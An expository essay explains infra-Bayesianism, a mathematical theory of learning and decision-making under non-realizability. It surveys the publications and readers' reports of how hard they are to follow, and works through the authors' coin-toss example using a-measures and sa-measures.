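# Why infra-Bayesian papers are widely reported as hard to read

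## What infra-Bayesianism is and what has been published on it

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and make decisions when its world is too complicated to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it and first published it in August 2020 as a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence where Appel writes as Diffractor. The opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, credits Kosoy with nearly every idea and theorem, and Appel with writing the text and filling out the proof sketches.

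An ordinary Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution over what may happen and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Kosoy and Appel keep the general scheme of priors and updates, but they replace the distribution with a set-like object and have the agent plan for the worst case within it. They call this object an infradistribution, and the prefix "infra" likewise marks the theory's counterparts of other familiar notions. Kosoy wanted such a theory for AI safety. In a March 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI alignment research, she explained that anyone who hopes to prove that a learning system will behave well must eventually deal with a world that none of the system's hypotheses describes.

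### Realizability

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete account of how the environment might behave, and a prior, which gives each one a probability. Learning theorists call the problem realizable if the true environment is on the list with a probability above zero. Strong theorems hold in that case, including one by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that guarantees the learner's predictions come to match what happens, provided it keeps to the same way of acting. If the true environment is missing from the list, the prior is misspecified and the guarantee no longer applies.

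The harm this does varies. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) gives the example of a learner that watches coin flips and assumes they come independently from a coin of fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. Under those assumptions, after *h* heads in *n* flips, the chance of heads next time is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the assumptions about the coin are true, the estimate converges on its bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the estimate settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best available approximation. If the runs double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the learner never recovers, because each run is long enough to mislead it about the next. After seven flips it has seen five heads and puts the chance of another at 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. After those it puts the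 chance of tails at 11/17, just before sixteen heads.

A longer list of hypotheses would not solve this. A learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be computationally simpler than the learner itself. The real world contains the learner and much else, so it is too complex to be one of them. Kosoy added on AXRP that a perfect self-model leads to paradox, because an agent that could predict its own next action could then do the opposite. She described Bayesian agents as having "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since they give probability one to this false claim.

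A commenter under Gelb's post questioned whether a learner needs to simulate the truth. Suppose a hidden rule assigns a number to every graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines). The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Both are infeasible to compute for large graphs in general, but a learner that can choose its own test cases can identify the rule by asking about a single graph of *n* points that are all joined, for which one rule gives *n* and the other gives 1. Someone replied that the example works but that such cases are contrived, because nobody can plausibly write down a list of hypotheses that is feasible to learn from and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though it makes the case for non-realizability a judgement about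 what people can build rather than a theorem.

### Credal sets, Knightian uncertainty and maximin

Kosoy and Appel address this problem by letting a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an endless string of bits. One hypothesis might be that every second bit is zero, with no commitment about the others. Mathematically, that hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every second bit is certain to be zero. Filan asked why a Bayesian could not average over the set. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the bits the hypothesis was meant to leave open, and that those bits may follow a pattern no computer could produce. An infra-Bayesian agent puts a prior over many such sets and learns to exploit whichever regularities hold.

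Such a set is a credal set, the standard object of an older field called imprecise probability. It must be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and closed, meaning it includes its own boundary. For a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the credal set is the whole interval, including the endpoints. The agent has no grounds for thinking 0.45 more likely than 0.55. Economists call this ignorance Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, to distinguish it from the ordinary uncertainty about how a coin of known bias will land.

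Suppose a bet on this coin pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected value could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent counts it as 0.4, the lowest. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, write the rule for a credal set Ψ and a payoff *f* as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] := \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]$$

where μ runs over the distributions in the set. An agent that picks the option with the highest such value follows the maximin rule. By the same reckoning a bet on tails is also worth 0.4, so the agent refuses either ticket at a price of 0.45, whereas a Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the interval values each at 0.5 and buys. Both tickets together are worth exactly 1 to either of them, because one of the two must pay. For the maximin agent, then, the separate values add up to only 0.8, which cannot happen with a single distribution.

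The theory is less pessimistic than this may look, because the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains this difference. If the agent gives probability one half to a fair coin and one half to the coin with the interval, the bet on heads is worth half of 0.5 plus half of 0.4, or 0.45. If it has no grounds for such weights, it pools the two hypotheses into one set and the value drops back to 0.4.

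Learning also softens the worst-case rule, because several hypotheses can be true at once. A coin whose real chance of heads is 0.58 satisfies both "between 0.4 and 0.6" and "between 0.55 and 0.6". Suppose the agent chooses each round between the bet and a sure 0.5. The wider interval alone favours the sure payment, but under the narrower one the bet is worth at least 0.55. Appel and Kosoy point out that an algorithm that learns well against every hypothesis on its list will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. In the 2020 posts, "Murphy" is the nickname for whatever picks the worst case, and the value computed against Murphy is a lower bound on what the agent can expect.

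Gelb argues for this caution with a betting game. Omega, an opponent who is good at predicting both facts and people, chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. Each has an even chance of a yes. A correct bet wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the player may decline. Bob, a Bayesian, calculates that any bet is worth five cents on average, so he plays. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he will get wrong, so he loses about 47 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that covers every way Omega might choose the question. Every bet has an expected loss under some member of that set, so she declines. Gelb acknowledges that Bob could avoid his losses too, but he would have to believe that his bet affects the true answer.

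Omega is the predictor in Newcomb's problem. It puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will not take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. Kosoy treats such puzzles as a special case of non-realizability, because a player cannot simulate Omega if Omega can simulate the player.

The theory adds to imprecise probability learning guarantees for agents that act on their environment and face the consequences. It also adds an update rule under which a plan that looked best in advance still looks best after each observation. Credal sets are too simple for this rule, so Kosoy and Appel define infradistributions in terms of more general pairs called sa-measures.

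### The published work

Appel and Kosoy first presented infra-Bayesianism in three main posts and five proof posts on 26 and 27 August 2020, according to LessWrong's index page *Infra-Bayesianism*. After the introduction, "Basic Inframeasure Theory" develops counterparts of expectation, updating and Bayes' theorem, and "Belief Functions And Decision Theory" covers environments that respond to the agent's policy, such as the predictor Omega. Appel extended the mathematics in "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory" in December 2020 and in two more posts in spring 2021. In November 2021, Kosoy published "Infra-Bayesian physicalism", which applies the theory to an agent reasoning about a universe that contains it.

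Academic publication came later. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) grew out of Kosoy's master's thesis. A multi-armed bandit is a standard learning problem in which a player repeatedly pulls one of several levers and learns by trial which pays best. In Kosoy's version, each lever has an unknown credal set instead of an unknown probability distribution, as if an adversary chose the odds from a fixed set after every pull.

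Appel and Kosoy then extended the work from bandits to a much wider class of decision problems. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but modelling the people around it takes a set of distributions, and those people's behaviour may depend on what the robot did before. The paper is about regret, the gap between what the best policy guarantees in the worst case and what the learner receives. For one family of problems, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound on total regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, whereas the earlier bound grew with its two-thirds power. Average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero faster than the earlier bound implied. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can do as well. The paper extends a method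 known as the decision-estimation coefficient, so it is informally called the decision-estimation paper.

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is a new five-part account of the theory. It goes from ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) through credal sets to Newcomb's problem. The post with Bob and Ingrid is the first part.

In a 2026 paper, Aryal and fourteen colleagues, who include neither Kosoy nor Appel, present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It is a proof of concept for small problems in which the situation does not change from one choice to the next. The agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of corner points, just as a polygon can be stored as a list of its vertices. In their tests, it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty,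 and it took only one box in Newcomb's problem.

| Date | Work | Author | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 to April 2021 | The 2020 sequence | Appel (as Diffractor) and Kosoy | Forum posts and proof posts |
| November 2021 | "Infra-Bayesian physicalism" | Kosoy | Forum post and two proof posts |
| May 2024 | *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | Kosoy | Preprint; article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, July 2025 |
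| April 2025 | *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* | Appel and Kosoy | Preprint; paper at the Conference on Learning Theory, summer 2025 |
| May to December 2025 | *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* | Gelb | Five forum posts, with proof posts |
| May 2026 | *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL* | Aryal and colleagues | Preprint; workshop paper at the Reinforcement Learning Conference |

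Kosoy has also written on related questions without naming the theory in the title or abstract. For example, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that may give several answers at once.

Most writing on infra-Bayesianism can be called "papers" only loosely. The two peer-reviewed articles by the theory's founders cover only credal sets, the simplest case. Forum posts are still the main source for infradistributions in general and their update rule. When Aryal and colleagues needed definitions of both for an academic workshop, they cited those posts.

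## What readers and would-be collaborators report

Anyone who wants the general theory therefore has to learn it from the forum posts, and a number of people have described how it went. Most worked on AI alignment or were considering it, and started out hoping the theory would be worth learning.

### Shimi, Shah and Demski

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who posts as adamShimi, published a guide to the 2020 sequence in January 2021, five months after it began. He called the posts "really dense" and hard to understand fully, with a lot of advanced mathematics presented as in a textbook. He wrote that Kosoy and Appel are both very good at providing intuitions, and he attributed the difficulty to the complexity of the theory and to links to earlier research that the posts leave implicit or mention only quickly. The point about links is a mild criticism of the writing, since the posts could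 have explained them.

Shimi said he had not read enough measure theory (the general mathematics of size and probability) or functional analysis (roughly, linear algebra in infinitely many dimensions) to follow everything without going back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages. Even then, the abstractions gave him trouble. He also had help that an ordinary reader lacks, because Kosoy and Appel answered all his questions and commented on his draft. He still could not say exactly where the theory needs one of the conditions in the definition of an infradistribution, and he asked his own readers to take it on trust. He was also confused by an omission that had little to do with gaps in his mathematics. The post on decision theory relies on functions that take a policy and return a set, but it never states outright that, under the right conditions, these sets are infradistributions, the central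 object of the previous post.

Rohin Shah, who read and summarised other people's research for his Alignment Newsletter, wrote that he had "finally" understood the sequence well enough to summarise it. He credited Kosoy's interview on AXRP, which came out more than six months after the first posts. He correctly explained what the theory is for, how its update rule works and how it handles Newcomb's problem, but added that he did not yet understand it that well.

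In his summary, Shah presented the theory as a way to make decisions under Knightian uncertainty. One of the theory's founders replied in the discussion below it that decision theorists already had such methods, and that the new part was the combination with reinforcement learning. So a professional summariser had misjudged which part was original, even after going through the posts and a long interview.

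Shah also could not see why the agent should assume the worst. He thought best-case reasoning might work equally well if the rest of the theory were changed to match. The founder agreed that it would in Newcomb's problem, but said that only the worst-case rule guarantees the agent a minimum level of performance whenever one of its hypotheses is true. Shah accepted this explanation.

Shah's last question, which was harder to settle, was what fact about the world determines which infradistribution an agent ought to have. For a credal set the answer is easy, because the set amounts to a claim that it contains the true distribution. But suppose that every second bit of a string comes from another agent, who seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. A cautious person might place a small bet on 1. Under a credal set that leaves those bits entirely open, it is best not to bet, and under credal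 sets generally the best stake on a single bet is always everything or nothing. Under a more general infradistribution, a small stake can be best. To Shah this looked like choosing the set to rationalise the behaviour, when the facts ought to determine the set and the set ought to determine the behaviour. He added that he and the founder seemed to agree about the mathematics, but that the philosophical implications confused him and perhaps they should leave the philosophy alone for a while. The founder still replied, explaining that a general infradistribution gives a different guaranteed minimum for each possible true distribution, so it can be thought of as a fuzzy property that a distribution has to some degree. Cleaner notation would probably not have prevented Shah's confusion.

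By March 2022 the difficulty had led to a job advertisement. Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, wanted someone to explain infra-Bayesianism to everyone else. Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, thought infra-Bayesianism very promising. He compared it with logical induction, an earlier theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before there has been time to prove them. Neither theory assumes realizability, but he thought infra-Bayesianism much better suited to proving that an agent's decisions will turn out well.

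Demski had talked to several people who had strongly "bounced off" the existing write-ups of infra-Bayesianism, and he was tempted to conclude that the experience was "near-universal". He had carefully worked through the first three posts himself and had gone back to his notes more than once, but he still was not fluent enough to apply the concepts confidently in his own work, even where they seemed relevant. He also mentioned a post whose author had asked whether the major write-up on infra-Bayesian physicalism had been overlooked.

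The advertised job required a rare combination of skills. Applicants had to understand the mathematics fully (mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, according to Demski) and be good editors with good judgement about mathematical exposition. The work would probably include writing new accounts from the ground up and helping with a textbook and an exercise sheet. A commenter later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire and some output, and the reply was "Yes", with no details.

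### The replies to the advertisement

One reader with a background in mathematics, who had recently been excited about rigorous mathematical work on alignment, had "definitely" bounced off the write-ups. The reader said that it is not clear to someone who doesn't already know what the theory is about that learning it is worth the time, so good pay might matter for attracting people who were undecided. Someone else guessed that this kind of explanatory work might cost $50,000 to $100,000.

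Another person had "read" (their quotation marks) the first four posts before giving up. After seeing the advertisement, they tried a later post, "The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs", hoping for a summary, but it was very long and not a summary. They then looked for the inventors of inframeasure theory, their textbook and their conference talks. They searched for videos and found none. They realised only after going back to the first post that Kosoy and Appel were the inventors, and that the sequence was explaining original research more or less for the first time.

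By the end of this, the reader still did not know what an inframeasure is "in words", and guessed that it might be an ordinary Bayesian model whose possibilities are themselves Bayesian agents with incompatible priors, so that one could update on one's updates. The reader suspected that this guess was wrong, and it is, because such a model still averages out to a single distribution.

One person answered that an infradistribution is a generalisation of a set of probability distributions (a credal set) and, unlike such a set, has a good update rule. They added that one cannot simply update every distribution in the set, but admitted they had forgotten why. One of the theory's founders explained that an agent that updates each distribution separately loses dynamic consistency, which means that it may abandon the plan that looked best in advance. This is the main reason the theory needs more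 than credal sets, and someone who could explain the theory's purpose clearly had forgotten it. The founder added that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993 using different terms, so a search for "inframeasure" would not have led anyone to it.

The most specific request came from a reader who wanted a clean, self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that conveys the main insight, even if it is less general and partly informal. It would fall between the informal accounts, such as the podcast and Shah's summary, and the sequence itself, which seemed to require wading through a lot of uninteresting material before "the juicy bits". The reader's model was the paper on logical induction, which also has technical parts they never understood or have since forgotten, but whose main idea comes across in a short version and a talk. The reader said they had not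 yet read any of the technical parts of infra-Bayesianism, so their comment is good evidence of how the sequence looks from outside, but not of how hard the mathematics is for someone who starts on it.

One person replied that the AXRP episode was the first thing on the subject they had not given up on. A self-described lay reader, who was confused about the theory but sensed it was important, offered to test an article written for non-specialists.

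Similar comments appear elsewhere on the forum. Under the opening post of the sequence, one reader calls it their favourite work of 2020 on the foundations of agency, "without actually understanding it". The comment still summarises the core idea fairly and raises a sensible objection, that the theory requires a worst-case search over all possibilities, which no physical agent could carry out.

A reader with much less preparation asked whether all the heavy mathematics was needed. They knew some linear algebra, got lost in topology soon after the definition of an open set, and had repeatedly given up on presentations of the theory. They pictured an agent that starts with a convex set of distributions, removes any that its observations prove impossible, and chooses by the worst case among the rest. They believed this picture was wrong but could not say what it left out. One thing it leaves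 out is how well each distribution predicted the evidence. If one distribution gave an observation a 50% chance and another gave it 1%, the agent in this picture keeps both and treats them equally afterwards.

### Three and a half months with a mentor

David Matolcsi had more training and time than most of these readers. He came from pure mathematics and chose infra-Bayesianism because it was the alignment research closest to his own field. He studied it for about three and a half months, with Kosoy as his mentor, on SERI MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. In his February 2023 review, he wrote that he had not come even close to understanding the theory "on a really detailed level". He also reported Kosoy's remark that only three people in the world fully understood the sequence. When one commenter asked who the third was, besides Kosoy and Appel,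 another suggested that it might now be Matolcsi.

His case makes it hard to blame the difficulty entirely on missing prerequisites, because he had a mathematician's education, three months to read and think, and access to the person who developed the ideas. He still learned a good deal. He wrote a second, more technical post on how the theory deals with non-realizability, and he argued that an awkward feature of infra-Bayesian physicalism also appears in the ordinary theory under a single, fairly natural assumption. Kosoy's remark was reported second-hand, however, and full understanding is a high standard for a sequence with that many proofs. A few months is also not long to spend on a new area of research mathematics.

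Matolcsi wrote the review for the person he had been half a year earlier, and his main advice was to put off reading. He suggested that newcomers who care about the questions choose one, look at some related work and try to build their own framework for it first. He expected that most would not get far, but saw a real chance that somebody would find an approach in which progress comes more easily. He thought even those who failed would then understand why Kosoy made the choices she did, and he somewhat regretted not spending a few weeks on this himself. He was firmer about physicalism, whose basic objects nest sets within sets about five levels deep, and suggested that people try their own ideas before looking at it closely at all. He recommended that anyone still set on learning infra-Bayesianism wait for a more readable version, which Kosoy had told him somebody was writing.

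He also doubted his own motives. He compared himself to a man with a hammer looking for nails, and thought many other mathematicians came to the theory the same way, because it was the most mathematical proposal in alignment. He said this did not apply to Kosoy.

### Whether it would be worth the effort

Shimi found the theory hard to follow. Matolcsi could follow a fair amount of it, and most of his review is about his doubt that it led to enough. He had seen the problems set out at the start of each post and the "imposing wall of mathematical formulas" below them, and assumed that the formulas solved most of the problems. He later concluded that there were surprisingly few results, though he thought the output impressive for basically two people working on hard questions for a few years.

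To make this concrete, he went through the known failings of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the best expected outcome. It cannot be built in practice, but theories of this kind usually start from it.

| Problem with AIXI | What Matolcsi thought infra-Bayesianism offered, February 2023 |
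|---|---|
| Nobody can compute its prior, and it learns extremely slowly | Nothing yet |
| It cannot learn about irreversible harm without risking it | Nothing yet; this needs a separate theory |
| It has no guarantee when the truth is missing from its hypotheses | An improvement, of unclear size |
| It does not know how to play against an agent like itself | Only very preliminary results |
| It faces predictors, as in Newcomb's problem | A good treatment, with one minor failure that a little randomness seems to repair |

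Matolcsi judged physicalism most harshly. In that theory, running a computation can never count as worse than not running it, so an agent would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy knew about the problem. The best answer Matolcsi had heard was that the available universe is probably finite, so a hell would take up room the agent could use for something better. He did not find this reassuring and considered the framework a failure, although he thought its questions were the most interesting in the programme.

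In a later exchange with Kosoy, he conceded that it had been somewhat unfair to say there were no results, and he distinguished internal results from external ones. In complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers, he gave Cauchy's integral formula as an internal result, a beautiful fact about the functions themselves. The subject became important because it also answered questions that people had asked before it existed, such as how the prime numbers are distributed. By this standard, he counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external and most of the other theorems as internal. He thought outsiders expected far more, and recalled that a group of young researchers had once written to ask him whether they could already combine several competing scientific theories into one infra-Bayesian model.

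Kosoy partly agreed but thought the line was blurry because it depends on the problem one starts from. Most of complex analysis is internal to someone who cares only about prime numbers, but the same theorems are external if complex functions are the natural way to state the original problem. Kosoy wanted to create a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She meant infra-Bayesianism to be part of it, so she saw its theorems as partly external from the outset. She acknowledged that the results on bandits concerned very simple toy models, but said they might be necessary steps towards stronger bounds on regret. A bound could even be so strong that any algorithm satisfying it would probably be a general intelligence, and she thought nobody would call that result internal. She was comfortable with a research programme that had only internal results for a long time, though she recognised that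 not everyone would be.

Kosoy's point about the distinction seems right, but it doesn't much help the newcomer Matolcsi had in mind, who has to decide whether to spend several months on the theory without sharing her confidence that the steps will lead to useful results. Matolcsi reports that she agreed there was no strong evidence yet that the approach would be especially fruitful, and that she would have been happy for someone to find a better one.

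Kosoy's bandit paper, her paper with Appel on regret, and the small working agent built by Aryal and colleagues all came after that exchange. The two papers by the founders need only credal sets. In the replies to Demski, one of the founders had already doubted that good guarantees required the update rule. Good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice, and early progress on them pointed to a class of objects even narrower than credal sets. Physicalism seemed to work better with a wider class, and in the theory's version of logic each class had advantages. So a reader who gave up over sa-measures in 2020 was stuck on a part of the theory that its main published theorems about learning do not use.

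Some people doubted the payoff for reasons that a list of theorems would not address. Matolcsi questioned whether ideal agents are a good guide to real ones. He imagined the first dangerous AI systems as about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined, and asked whether a better theory of optimisation would have helped British generals predict Napoleon, or helped his schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful. He thought not, because such minds are a patchwork of rough methods and only loosely resemble ideal agents.

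A commenter under his review objected to the way the theory handles Newcomb's problem. To represent a perfect predictor, Kosoy and Appel let the environment guess what the agent will do and grant infinite reward whenever the guess is wrong, which they call the Nirvana trick. An agent that plans for the worst doesn't count on the infinite reward, so it reasons as if the guess will be right and takes only one box. The commenter asked why anyone would add these cases by hand only to ignore them, when one could cross them out, and felt that the theory gave back what its users had put in. One of the founders replied that a more general version does without the trick, and that the puzzle matters because of what it shows about learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays an arbitrary Newcomb-like game repeatedly can fail to reach the best reward, whereas an infra-Bayesian one provably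 reaches it under a condition on what the predictor may respond to. The commenter took one insight from this, that the usual rival decision theories assume an agent who already knows how the world works, but otherwise decided that the philosophical disagreement was too deep to justify a closer study.

The two complaints are hard to separate because people need to follow the theory before they can judge its worth. Demski's mathematician made both in one sentence. Another forum user, who hoped for an opinion from one of the founders of the alignment field, wrote that very few people seemed able to evaluate Kosoy's claims directly, so the theory had received very little discussion. The user thought the few who did discuss it seemed reasonably impressed.

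### How far the testimony can be trusted

Nobody appears to have surveyed the theory's readers. All these accounts come from volunteers on one forum and its sister site, and it is unknown how many people opened the posts. Demski said only that conversations with several people tempted him to conclude that the difficulty was "near-universal". His advertisement also invited complaints, since it announced a communication problem and asked how to solve it. Readers who found the sequence clear had little reason to comment, and any who applied for the job would have done so privately. But people who closed the first technical post after a minute and forgot about it left no comment either.

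It is hard to find readers who call the technical posts easy, but some got what they needed. Under the opening post, several people argued in detail about whether an agent should stick to a plan it made in advance. One reader could not see what limits Murphy in choosing the worst case, since if the only rule is that a chessboard must show a legal position, Murphy can always reply with checkmate. One of the authors explained that such a hypothesis drops out of the calculation because it gives the same bad result whatever the agent does, so the agent plans for the hypotheses in which its choices matter. The reader said the answer helped. These exchanges were about the introduction, which leaves the full definitions to the next post. Aryal and colleagues got far enough with the technical posts to build their agent, so people other than the founders can evidently use the theory, at least for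 small problems.

It is also unclear what the posts should be compared with. Nearly everyone reads research mathematics slowly, and none of these readers describes finishing a comparable work in functional analysis in less time. Only one reader makes a comparison, to logical induction, and that reader had not read the technical parts of infra-Bayesianism.

Reports from the readers who put in the most work deserve the most weight. Shimi lacked some of the mathematics but had the authors' help, Matolcsi had the mathematics and a mentor, and Demski studied three posts repeatedly but could not use them. All three had trouble after a serious attempt, so impatience cannot be the whole explanation. Their reports are less reliable about the cause of the difficulty. Shimi attributed it to the theory itself, while Demski wanted to hire an editor, which makes sense only if better writing would help.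 Readers who get stuck can say where, but they usually cannot tell whether a better explanation of that step was possible.

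## The coined terms and notation, tried on a small example

Several of these readers could not say why an agent should not simply update each distribution in its set separately. In their introduction, Appel and Kosoy, signing as Diffractor and Vanessa, show why with an example about one coin toss. The example takes only arithmetic, so it is a fair test of which new terms a reader needs and which are there for the proofs.

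### The coin example

An agent watches a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". Its reward depends on which of two environments it is in, and it has no grounds for assigning either one a probability. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

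Before the toss, the agent can choose among four plans. The last column of this table gives the lower of each plan's two average rewards, which is the average reward the plan guarantees.

| Plan | Average in COPY | Average in REVERSE HEADS | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
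| Name the opposite side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

By the maximin rule, the agent plans to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin lands heads. That had a chance of one half in both environments, so the evidence favours neither, and it seems natural to keep both and consider only what comes next. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer cares what it says, although before the flip it had a good reason to plan on "tails".

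A commenter under the introduction suspected that the indifferent agent might be right, and proposed changing one number. Suppose "heads" earned 0.1 instead of 0 when the coin lands heads in REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" would still be the best plan in advance, but an agent that looked only ahead would now prefer "heads", because its worst case would be 0.1 rather than 0. The commenter asked why the agent should stick to its earlier plan. One of the theory's founders answered that the same question arises for Bayes' rule, since nothing forces people to tie their present beliefs to their earlier ones. The founder added that consistency matters for learning because the standard guarantees are about how well an agent performs as judged by its prior.

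The conflict also arises when the agent can randomise, although Appel and Kosoy leave out randomised plans and treat any random number generator as part of the environment. With randomisation, the agent's best plan would be to say "tails" after seeing tails and, after seeing heads, to say "heads" one time in four. This plan guarantees 0.625. But if the agent saw heads and then considered only what came next, it would say each word half the time, and the whole plan's guarantee would drop to 0.5.

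To stay consistent, the agent has to keep track of what it would have gained if the coin had landed the other way. If it would have said "tails" on tails, it had an even chance of collecting 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so it carries forward 0.5 and 0.25. Rewards on heads also count for half, because heads had an even chance too. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, so the agent keeps to its plan of saying "tails".

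Suppose instead that the agent had mistakenly committed to saying "heads" on tails. It now carries forward 0 from COPY and, as before, 0.25 from REVERSE HEADS. "Heads" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" is worth 0 and 0.75. "Heads" guarantees 0.25 and "tails" guarantees 0, so the agent should say "heads". The coin, the environments and the evidence are unchanged, but the best choice has reversed because of what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails.

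A Bayesian can ignore the value carried forward because, when the agent averages over the two environments, that value adds the same amount to both options and cancels out. It doesn't cancel here because the agent takes a minimum, and the amount added differs between the environments. A newcomer may well find this hard to accept, and new vocabulary can't be the reason because the example hasn't used any so far.

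### The same example as a-measures

An a-measure puts these numbers into a pair (*m*, *b*). The first part, *m*, is a measure. It assigns a nonnegative number to each outcome, like a probability distribution, but the numbers need not add up to 1. The second part, *b*, is the value carried forward. The "a" stands for affine, which describes a linear function plus a constant.

Only two outcomes remain once the coin has landed heads: the agent wins 1 or it gets 0. So *m* here is just two amounts, the one for winning followed by the one for losing. These are the pairs for an agent that would have said "tails" on tails:

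| Environment | If the agent says "heads" | If the agent says "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | ((0.5, 0), 0.5), worth 1 | ((0, 0.5), 0.5), worth 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | ((0, 0.5), 0.25), worth 0.25 | ((0.5, 0), 0.25), worth 0.75 |
| Guarantee | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each column is a set of a-measures, and its guarantee is what Appel and Kosoy call the expectation with respect to the set. For a set *B* and a function *f* that gives every outcome a payoff between 0 and 1, they define it as

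$$\mathbb{E}_B(f) := \inf_{(m,b)\in B}\big(m(f)+b\big)$$

Here *m*(*f*) is the sum of each amount times its payoff, and "inf" means the least value, or the limit the values approach if there is no least value. When every *m* is a full probability distribution and every *b* is zero, the result is the worst-case expectation of a credal set.

Both environments gave heads the same chance, so the coin example shows little about why the amounts in *m* need to shrink. The earlier case, where an observation had a 50% chance under one hypothesis and 1% under another, shows this better. Shrinking the measures to 0.5 and 0.01 records the difference. But with shrinking alone, nothing the agent did could be worth more than 0.01 under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis would nearly always be the worst case and determine the decision, despite having predicted the evidence badly. The value carried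 forward corrects this. If the agent would have received the full reward of 1 had the observation not occurred, the hypotheses carry 0.5 and 0.99. The total then ranges from 0.5 to 1 under the first hypothesis and from 0.99 to 1 under the second, so the agent's decision depends almost entirely on the first.

An ordinary Bayesian update ends by dividing so that the probabilities sum to 1 again. Appel and Kosoy instead subtract a constant and rescale so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has value 1. In the coin example, this means subtracting 0.25 from every *b*, then dividing both parts of each pair by 0.5. The guarantees become 0 and 0.5, and "tails" is still the better choice.

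Appel and Kosoy call the divisor the probability of the observation, which uses the word very loosely. For the observation with chances of 50% and 1%, this "probability" is 0.5 if the agent would have received the full reward had the observation not occurred, and 0.01 if it would have received nothing. They acknowledge this and suggest thinking of the number as how much the agent cares about the situation, given how well it does elsewhere. The arithmetic is simple, but a reader who takes "probability" in its usual sense will misread the formula.

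### Signed measures and upper completion

Nothing so far has involved a negative amount. An sa-measure is a pair in which *m* may have negative parts, so long as *b* is large enough to cover them. The condition is

$$b + m^-(1) \ge 0$$

where *m*⁻(1) is the total negative mass, written as a negative number. For example, ((0.5, −0.2), 0.3) qualifies because 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The least favourable payoffs for this pair are 0 for winning and 1 for losing, and even then it is worth 0.1. In general, the condition ensures that the pair is never worth less than zero, provided payoffs stay between 0 and 1.

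Writing the negative part as a negative number goes against the usual convention, in which both parts are positive and one subtracts the second from the first. This was apparently one of the points that confused a reader of the first technical post, which develops the basic theory. Appel agreed that he should probably change it, but said the pages with the proofs were extremely slow to edit.

Sa-measures give each infradistribution a standard form. Two different sets of pairs can assign the same guarantee to every payoff function, and Appel and Kosoy wanted to count such sets as one. So they take the upper completion, which means adding every sa-measure to every member of the set. An sa-measure is never worth less than zero, so the new members can't lower the minimum. Appel and Kosoy also prove that, for a closed convex set, the completion contains every pair that can be included without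 changing a guarantee. Two completed sets of this kind are therefore identical exactly when they give the same guarantees.

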